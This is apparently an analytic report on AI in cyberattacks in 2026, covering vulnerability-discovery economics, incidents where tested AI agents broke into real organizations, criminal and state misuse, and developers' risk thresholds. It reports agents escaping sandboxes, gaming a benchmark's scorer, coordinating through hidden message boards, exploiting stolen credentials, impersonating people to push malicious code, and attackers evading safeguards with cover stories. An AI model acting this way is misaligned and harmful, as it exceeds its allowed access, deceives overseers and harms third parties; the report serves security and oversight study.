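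A simple calculation shows why the change could be rough. Suppose a program has N serious flaws. Attackers find a share a of them, while defenders independently find a share d and fix a share f of what they find. The number of flaws that attackers can use is then:

N × a × (1 − d × f)

With 100 flaws and both sides searching equally well, the result depends heavily on how many of the discovered flaws defenders fix:

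| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix 12% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 5 | About 5 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

Even if defenders fix every flaw they find, better search at first gives attackers more flaws to use, and defenders gain the advantage only when the search finds nearly all the flaws. At the rate of fixing in Anthropic's public record, better search helps attackers however complete the search becomes. This case is pessimistic because maintainers will fix more of those flaws in time. The two sides may also use similar models and find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders.

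Chauvin expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult because AI helps attackers turn published fixes into exploits, while many devices get updates slowly or not at all. He adds that attackers used to ignore many useful flaws because they lacked time. In 2025, the US government added about 240 flaws to its list of those attackers use, while about 4,000 flaws received a "critical" rating. AI could let attackers use many more of them.

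Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, citing fuzzing as a precedent. People once worried that fuzzing would help attackers, and it did, but it is now a standard tool of defence. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through the existing code.

The optimistic view depends on there being few serious flaws left to find. Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, earlier models and older tools had together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined, so no later model would find as many there. He is less sure about subtle flaws, such as weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. The flaws later found in curl fit his estimate fairly well, because nearly all were minor, but one was high-severity, so the remaining flaws can still matter. Anthropic's list of candidate flaws grew by nearly 12,000 between September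 and November. This could be because better models keep finding more in the same code, or only because Anthropic was scanning more projects.

A stronger reason to doubt the long-run argument is that it depends on people installing fixes as well as finding flaws. Models have made flaws much cheaper to find, but reviewing, repairing and updating software has not improved to a similar degree. If this continues, attackers will have more and more known flaws to use against organizations that are slow to update, even after developers have fixed those flaws. Repairing software also doesn't stop an intruder who gets in with a stolen password, and Chauvin himself expects AI-run intrusions to remain a problem for much longer than software flaws.

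So far, the attacks have been less severe than this argument might suggest. By early November, VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 recorded vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. This is partly because defenders found these flaws first, and the count doesn't include flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret. Exploitation has also risen less than discovery, but this could be a delay if attackers are still working through the flaws that researchers published this year.

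Organizations that install fixes quickly should benefit earliest. The AI searches of 2026 let a hardened Tidewell fix many flaws that an intruder might otherwise have used, while a company that takes months to update faces more publicly known flaws than before. But if an attacker's model finds a flaw in Tidewell's login server before a fix exists, the company has to rely on limited account permissions and on someone noticing the intruder.

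## Real systems breached by models during testing

In 2026, AI models under test broke into the live systems of organizations that had not agreed to take part. Some models got out of sealed test environments, and others had internet access that testers had left open, by mistake or on purpose. These incidents lack the controls of a benchmark, and most of the accounts come from the companies whose models broke in. But some of the systems had working alarms and people who responded to them, which very few tests had included.

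### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability at the time with ExploitGym, the exploit-building test.

According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that it never intended to release. The model is about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the filters that its public version has. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the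 research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The trouble started when agents got stuck on tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave one another messages through an internal service that supplied them with software. In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in those messages.

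OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer not obtained by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

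The dates below come from OpenAI's report, except the date the agents' access ended, which comes from Wijk and colleagues. Times are in UTC.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server reveals internal credentials to an agent |
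| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time |
| 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of machines that Hugging Face manages together |
| 13 July | Agents download four private code repositories, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
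| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

The agents ran code on 41 production servers, which provide Hugging Face's service to users, and gained full control of at least one. They also took some private data, as well as credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports roughly 17,600 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on 11 July.

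The attack combined previously unknown flaws with credentials left exposed on the internet. Epoch AI counts at least three such flaws across the two companies' systems. The agents also used other people's accounts and machines as stepping stones. One belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. Modal's chief technology officer said that the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet and that the attack did not compromise Modal's own platform (quoted in Willison, 2026).

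SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security professionals, argues that the agents' speed and autonomy were new but their techniques were familiar. It says that once the agents could run code, they advanced mostly by using credentials. That seems right for the later stages, but the agents first had to exploit previously unknown flaws to get out of OpenAI's test environment and onto Hugging Face's servers.

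Some of the agents' attempts failed. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took over a server, but Hugging Face's permission limits kept it from reading more widely. Another agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. As of 13 July, the agents had also not found a general way to fool the scorer, which was the purpose of the attack.

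### Who noticed the agents

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to pick out the serious security alerts. Staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data.

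The agents did relatively little that the defenders could notice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was somewhat cautiously finding out what it could do and was not trying to break things.

OpenAI had more warning and reacted more slowly. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. By then the agents had taken administrator control of the service that supplied their software. They used it so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July.

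OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the route the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, then exploited flaws in the service that neither OpenAI nor the service's maker had known about.

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and used a recently published flaw to take full control of a machine. They then gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud. The agents had started inside OpenAI's network, so this does not show that they could have broken in from outside.

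Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI missed or failed to act on the earlier alerts, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate when it already knew what to look for.

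### How hardened Hugging Face was

OpenAI's report concludes that the agents successfully attacked "hardened production environments". Hugging Face had several of the protections a hardened target needs. It monitored its systems, its alarm worked, and its staff removed the intruders. It also limited what each server could read and kept its private code behind a company network.

But the servers the agents entered process files from strangers, and the credentials on those servers gave access to several other systems. One credential let the agents join the company network that protected the private code.

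The response was also slow for an attack this fast. The agents first ran commands on a Saturday afternoon and lost access on the following Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests alarms did not reliably reach someone that quickly before.

About four hours after first running commands, the agents had a key to Hugging Face's internal network. After about eight hours, they had administrator-level access to a cluster. If someone on duty at a hardened Tidewell had disconnected the first server within an hour, that would probably have prevented most of what the agents went on to gain. Waiting until the next morning, or taking as long as OpenAI did on 19 July, would have been too late.

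Hugging Face was therefore harder to attack than the unmonitored networks AISI uses in its tests, but it was not fully hardened. The agents got past real defences that had gaps a more careful company could have closed.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organizations in six of those runs. The models were solving capture-the-flag tasks and had been told they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the tests, had left the connection open.

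Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic does not report how many runs reached a live system, so this ratio is not a success rate.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs, all against a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so before the registry's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

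Anthropic describes the methods as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. It was able to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the breach. A model that tries 9,000 targets can succeed if just one is poorly protected. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that models can break into poorly protected systems, but weak evidence about hardened ones.

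Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The released version of Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. So a model that fails on a long simulated attack may still be able to break into real organizations, perhaps because some are easier targets than the simulation.

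In all four incidents, an agent worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours per run. One agent was evidently enough to break into a weakly protected company.

Anthropic at first said that the models attacked because they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. After closer study, it concluded that they tended to explain away strong evidence that the systems were real. The internal research model stopped once it recognized that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of that attempt.

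### AISI's test and Meta's disclosure

AISI's incident began on 25 July, during its test of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people and organizations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

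In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but it says that several attempts came close and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

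AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Its general monitoring did not pick up the traffic until three days after the behaviour began, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

The project's main defence was a person who read the code before accepting it. This check is useful against AI attackers because it doesn't depend on knowing about a particular software flaw. But a single refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would notice such an attempt, especially now that many of them have large numbers of AI-written reports to deal with.

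Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had gained internet access through an error by its testing partner and hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reports that the model also changed the victim's internal systems. The victim is undisclosed, according to a letter to Meta from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Outsiders can't tell how difficult the attack was without knowing who the victim was or what defenses it had.

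Meta's testing partner, Irregular, also supplied the tests in Anthropic's incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's four cases as a problem with how companies obtain their tests, rather than as four separate failures of the models. That problem explains how the models got online, but they still had to break into the companies on their own.

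### The incidents compared

| Incident | Hardness of target | Novelty of method | Human help | Detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Partly hardened, with working alarms but a slow response | Unknown flaws and exposed credentials | None during the attack | By Hugging Face, within days | Code run on 41 servers, control of one cluster, four private repositories taken |
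| OpenAI's models in OpenAI's own systems | Monitored, but the agents started inside | Unknown and recently published flaws | None during the attack | By OpenAI, after it had misjudged earlier alerts | Administrator-level access to part of its cloud |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Apparently weak | Basic | Internet left open by mistake | By Anthropic, up to several months later | Credentials or data taken from three organizations |
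| AISI's test | A project whose maintainer reviews new code | Mostly deception of people | Internet left open on purpose | By the maintainer, and by AISI after three days | Malicious code refused |
| Meta's test | Unknown | Unknown | Internet left open by mistake | Not disclosed | One company breached |

As far as the published accounts show, no person chose the targets or directed the agents in any of these cases, so by that measure they are autonomous intrusions. They go beyond the usual definition in one respect, because the testers had not asked for an attack on a real organization.

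### Many agents, missing safeguards and luck

The attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents than any of the others. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

A rare success becomes likely when many agents try. If each of 700 agents independently had a 0.5% chance of finding a way in, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. These agents also shared what they found. The agent that discovered the 14 user credentials also found the first way to make a Hugging Face server reveal internal data. After another agent repeated this and posted the method, hundreds more joined in. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to high-level access in several clusters.

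Wijk and colleagues are less sure how much the agents' organization helped. Some agents coordinated and assigned work to others, but agents also duplicated work and came into conflict. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The number of agents probably mattered most for finding the first way in and for the speed of what followed. A criminal group would have to pay to run a similar number, while OpenAI was already running them for its test.

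All the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. OpenAI reports its standard filters would have flagged the activity. In its later experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the software and instructions that its customers get. Anthropic says the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. An ordinary customer of either company is therefore unlikely to set off such an attack by accident, but an attacker with an open-weight model of similar ability would face no such filters.

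The agents were lucky several times. Someone had published working credentials for Hugging Face, a real company had the same name as an invented one, and a security company's scanner held credentials that led further into its systems. Hugging Face was lucky too, because early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main attack coordinators the researchers had identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The agents might have got further if they had kept running.

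Lucky finds like these are more common than they seem. An attacker that can search thousands of systems with little effort will regularly find a poorly secured one, even if nobody can predict which. Luck matters much more when the attacker has to get into one particular, well-run company, and no published account gives the agents' failure rate at that. OpenAI mentions unsuccessful attacks but doesn't say how many there were.

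### Whether the breach was foreseeable

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone. In its view, results such as the takeovers of AISI's simulated corporate network had already shown that leading models could combine several exploits to get deeper into a system. On Irregular's FrontierCyber test, GPT-5.6 Sol had also found new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Epoch accepted that the details would have been hard to predict, and it treated the models' decision to attack a real company as a separate question.

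Epoch's case is persuasive for the individual skills. It is less persuasive for the attack as a whole, because the simulated networks it cites had no defenders and so could not have shown how far the agents would get before Hugging Face responded. The tests also did not measure what hundreds of agents could do by sharing their discoveries, which became public only a month after Epoch wrote. Epoch made its case after the event and cites no one who had forecast such a breach with a date and a probability.

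Before the agents reached Hugging Face, OpenAI staff had seen them get onto the internet and take over an internal service, a more direct warning than any benchmark could provide.

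## Attacks by criminals and states that used AI

Attacks by criminals and spies could be the best evidence of what AI can do outside a test, because the targets are real and their owners may fight back. But the public knows only about the attacks that somebody noticed, and nearly every account comes from a victim, a security company or the model's developer. Developers can see what attackers asked their models to do, but often not what happened on the victim's network. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the commands they see.

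### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned the group's accounts as it found them.

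The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Claude then surveyed the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

In each attack, people approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorized the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and decided which data to take and keep.

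Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pattern and speed of the requests, which reached several per second at peak. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours getting into a network and exploring it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. People account for only about 5% of the time in these examples, less than the 10% to 20% implied by Anthropic's estimate, probably because the examples leave out choosing the targets and setting up the software.

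This was a supervised operation, one level below an autonomous intrusion. The operators also had to check Claude's output, which often contained exaggerated results, such as credentials that did not work and public information presented as an important discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle could be serious on a monitored network, because each failed login with an invented password could trigger an alert.

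The main criticism of Anthropic's account is that outsiders could check very little of it. The account names no victims and gives none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other companies look for the same intruders. It also does not explain the 80% to 90% figure in enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation. Anthropic sells Claude and recommends it to defenders in the same document, so the company had an interest in making it look capable. But Anthropic also disclosed that attackers had fooled Claude and that Claude had invented results, which makes the model look less reliable.

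Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show that the victims were hardened. It describes them as high-value but leaves out what protection they had and whether any of them noticed the intruders.

### What most attackers use AI for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of them (69%) had used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another within a victim's network.

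Guru and colleagues gave each Claude account in their sample a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all attackers who use Claude.

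### The best-documented cases of 2026

Intel 471's *How Much Does Anthropic’s Mythos Change Enterprise Security?* (2026) describes the most detailed case from the first months of 2026, a series of break-ins at Mexican government organizations. The other cases in this table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

| Attackers | What AI did | What people did | What the attackers reached |
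|---|---|---|---|
| One operator in Mexico's government networks | Wrote 20 exploits and generated about 75% of the commands | Gave more than 1,000 instructions | Nine organizations |
| Suspected Russian state spies | Ran much of the operation, including commands on victims' systems | Chose targets and adjusted the AI's instructions | Email from at least eight organizations and over 300,000 identity records |
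| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Set goals and demanded payment | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Searched for flaws in security products around the clock | Built the system and took part in the intrusions | An education company, a retailer and a government agency's citizen records |
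| One French-speaking activist | Surveyed targets, reviewed code and helped build an exploit | Chose political parties, media and related organizations | At least 14 of 42 targets |

The Mexican operator was more closely involved than the Chinese spies of 2025 were. Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 executed about 5,300 commands in 34 sessions, or at most about five commands per instruction. The 20 exploits targeted flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue, so the operator was apparently relying on unpatched machines.

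Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with credentials that the attackers had stolen or found exposed. The victims included an airline with tens of millions of passenger records, but a company's size is weak evidence of how secure it is.

The suspected Russian spies had harder targets, including Ukrainian government and military bodies. Their AI agents checked whether security products recognized the group's malicious programs and rewrote any that were detected. This could defeat a defence that depends on recognizing known programs, but not necessarily one that responds to unusual behaviour, such as an account suddenly copying thousands of emails. In July 2026, according to Anthropic, Microsoft described one part of this operation, an attack on hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi providers. That gives the case some support from outside Anthropic, which the 2025 account lacked. Anthropic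 also published technical traces for several of its 2026 cases.

The Chinese-speaking group's research is more relevant to hardened targets than its break-ins are, because it found flaws in software that hardened organizations rely on for protection. The group included undergraduates and used generally available models. Its agents found several previously unknown flaws in a major intrusion-detection product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. Another search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. The group tried to exploit such equipment at several government organizations, but Anthropic does not report that any attempt succeeded.

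Anthropic also reports a failed attempt to access an unreleased Claude model. A Russian-speaking criminal stole credentials from a company that supplies AI services, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and none worked. Published accounts of failed attacks on well-protected targets are rare, but this one comes from the company that withstood the attack.

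In all these operations, people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to profit. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more damaging.

### What Google found

Google can observe attacks through its Gemini models, its own research, and its security firm Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit in criminal hands that Google believes AI helped develop. Google bases this on the code, which has textbook formatting, lengthy explanations and an invented severity score.

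The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login in a popular administration tool, so the attacker still needed a valid password. The criminals planned to use it on many targets at once. Google warned the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with the attack.

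Google also found a suspected Chinese group using AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. The agents could choose their next tool without asking a person. Google describes reconnaissance and testing for flaws, but no successful break-in.

By November, Google had changed its assessment. Otto (2026) reports that, according to Google, Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack, using an AI system called exploit_agent. Google says that such tools succeed on their own but give up stealth for speed, leaving obvious traces.

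This is the strongest published claim that malicious attackers have reached the highest level of autonomy, as OpenAI's agents had at Hugging Face in July. The noise doesn't hinder the attacker on a network that nobody watches, but at a hardened Tidewell it would give the person on duty overnight something to respond to, provided that the attack took longer than the response.

### The Binance theft

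In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. AI played a part, but a small one compared with months of deception by people. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarizes the company's own incident report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer downloads a compromised developer tool; Binance detects the infection, replaces the computer and resets his credentials |
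| September | Another engineer, who is looking for a job, hears from a false recruiter and later downloads a malicious coding test |
| 20 October | The attackers use that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems |
| 29 October | The attackers use stolen credentials to start emptying the exchange's wallets |

The FBI and the US Secret Service blame a North Korean group called TraderTraitor for the Binance theft, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). North Korea denies it. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

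In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. Segal lists the other steps, including the false recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and says "None of it required a model."

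Segal's company sells a product for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in how people understand this attack, but the published sequence of events supports his view. North Korean groups may have used AI to write messages or prepare the false interviews, and Constantin notes that security experts have warned of this, but no step in the published sequence depended on it. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, has said that AI is helping attackers and that the industry suffers three or four hacks a day. He may be right about the industry, but that doesn't show that AI caused this theft.

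Binance was probably better defended than most of the victims in the other cases. It had caught the first infection, and it says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats during the year. The attackers got in by targeting its employees for five months. The theft shows that people can break into a fairly hardened company, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI system could do so alone.

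The simulated networks leave out one weakness. A company that gives an internal AI tool access to its systems also gives that access to any intruder who takes over the tool. The intruder then doesn't need to bring a capable model or get past an AI developer's account checks.

### How quickly attacks move

Defenders can install a fix between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack that uses it, and they can remove an intruder between the first entry and the theft.

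The evidence on the first period comes mainly from researchers. Intel 471 reports that researchers used ChatGPT to build a working exploit for a flaw in widely used communications software one day after the flaw was disclosed in April 2025. In December 2025, a researcher used an AI coding assistant to build an exploit for a MongoDB database flaw in about ten minutes, and published it a week after the flaw became public. Like the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, these cases show how soon attackers could have an exploit ready, but they don't show how soon real attacks began.

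Anthropic has times from real attacks for the second period. One ShinyHunters intrusion at a business software company went from first access to large-scale data theft within hours. Another went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours.

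Anthropic gives no times for similar attacks without AI, so it is hard to say how much of this speed is new. It also selected its most notable cases, which are probably faster than average. Still, three hours is close to the four hours OpenAI's agents needed to get a key to Hugging Face's internal network.

At Binance, the attackers waited nine days after taking over the developers' systems before starting the theft. They then drained five wallets of one currency within four minutes. A security team is unlikely to investigate an alarm and respond that quickly, whether or not the attackers use AI, so Binance's best chance was to find the intruders during those nine days.

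### Criminals and open-weight models

Attackers who use a closed model risk losing their accounts and leave a record with its developer. They can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model themselves. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hackers in Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get around its safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some got around them by claiming that they wanted to protect their own company.

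The forum discussions are evidence of interest, not of successful intrusions. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described them to Axios, also said that many of the AI-written exploits and malware in circulation were not very good. He thinks most attackers do not yet have the skill to use AI on the scale they would like.

Attackers could nevertheless use GLM-5.2 in place of some of the closed models in the 2026 cases. Anthropic's cases all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and GLM-5.2 is about as good as Opus 4.6 at AISI's puzzles.

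Many attackers have preferred to steal access to closed models. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, for a month. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. An attacker with a stolen key uses the model at someone else's expense and hides among a legitimate customer's requests, but the developer can still cancel the key.

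### Why so few autonomous break-ins are known

By spring 2026, the best models could take over a simulated corporate network without help, but in nearly all known attacks that year, a person still made important decisions. Much of the difference is because attackers were using weaker models, more like Opus 4.6, which never finished AISI's simulated corporate attack. They therefore needed more human judgement to get through a whole network. The public could not use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with any Mythos or Fable model up to August.

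Safeguards probably account for some of the rest. GPT-5.5 was publicly available, but it had completed the simulated attack only with its safeguards off. An attacker using the public version would have had to avoid refusals and bans throughout a long operation. The spies of 2025 did this for a while by using a cover story, until the volume of their activity led to their detection.

Attackers may also have little reason to give up control. In the 2025 examples, a person spent a few minutes reviewing hours of Claude's work. Removing that person would have saved almost no time and left nobody to catch an invented password or stop the agent from attacking the wrong organization. Full autonomy is more attractive to a group that wants to attack hundreds of targets at once and can tolerate failing at most of them.

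Easier methods also reduce the demand for such AI. A criminal who can buy a working password does not need a model that can break a browser. Anthropic found that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen credentials, deception and known flaws in unpatched machines. According to VulnCheck's figures, attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. This explanation applies least to hardened targets, where easy methods are more likely to fail, but the Binance case shows that deceiving an employee can work even there.

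Some autonomous break-ins have probably gone unnoticed or been mistaken for the work of people. Two of the organizations that Claude entered during Anthropic's tests had not noticed the intrusion. Google identified the exploit as AI-built partly by the style of its code comments, which a more careful criminal could delete.

Nobody can measure how many attacks are missing from the record, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that autonomous attacks are rare. Restricted access explains more of the gap up to August 2026 than it will from now on, because anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A group that runs it on its own hardware sends no requests that a developer could examine, and Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign through such requests.

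## Developers' and experts' judgements on hardened targets

The leading developers rate how dangerous a model's hacking ability is before releasing it, and the rating affects which safeguards they apply. On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to receive OpenAI's highest cyber rating. OpenAI had concluded that it could find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The same day, Anthropic put its strongest model, Mythos 5.1, in the lower of its two tiers. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two companies define their ratings.

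### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's levels come from its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that the company first published in December 2023. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions, labelled the exploit condition and the attack condition in the table. Anthropic's tiers come from its Frontier Compliance Framework, and Google DeepMind's threshold comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

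| Developer and level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical (exploit condition) | Find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention |
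| OpenAI, Critical (attack condition) | Devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal |
| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Give meaningful technical help with known methods, while still needing people to complete large operations |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Run operations completely alone, develop novel offensive capabilities and persist by adapting |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |

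A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold without entering a company's network, because meeting the exploit condition is enough. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires complete operations as well as new methods, but its definition doesn't mention hardened targets. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on harm, so a model could reach it by helping many people attack weak targets.

None of the cyber definitions includes a pass mark. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most of the biology tests have an indicative score that counts as a warning sign, often based on how well human experts do, but the cyber tests have no such scores. OpenAI instead makes a judgement based on both automated tests and experts' experiments. It has also replaced many of its tests. It retired the puzzle tests it once used to assess the High level because they had become saturated, and judged Astra mainly on how well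 it could build exploits.

### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. It later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that its models could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish.

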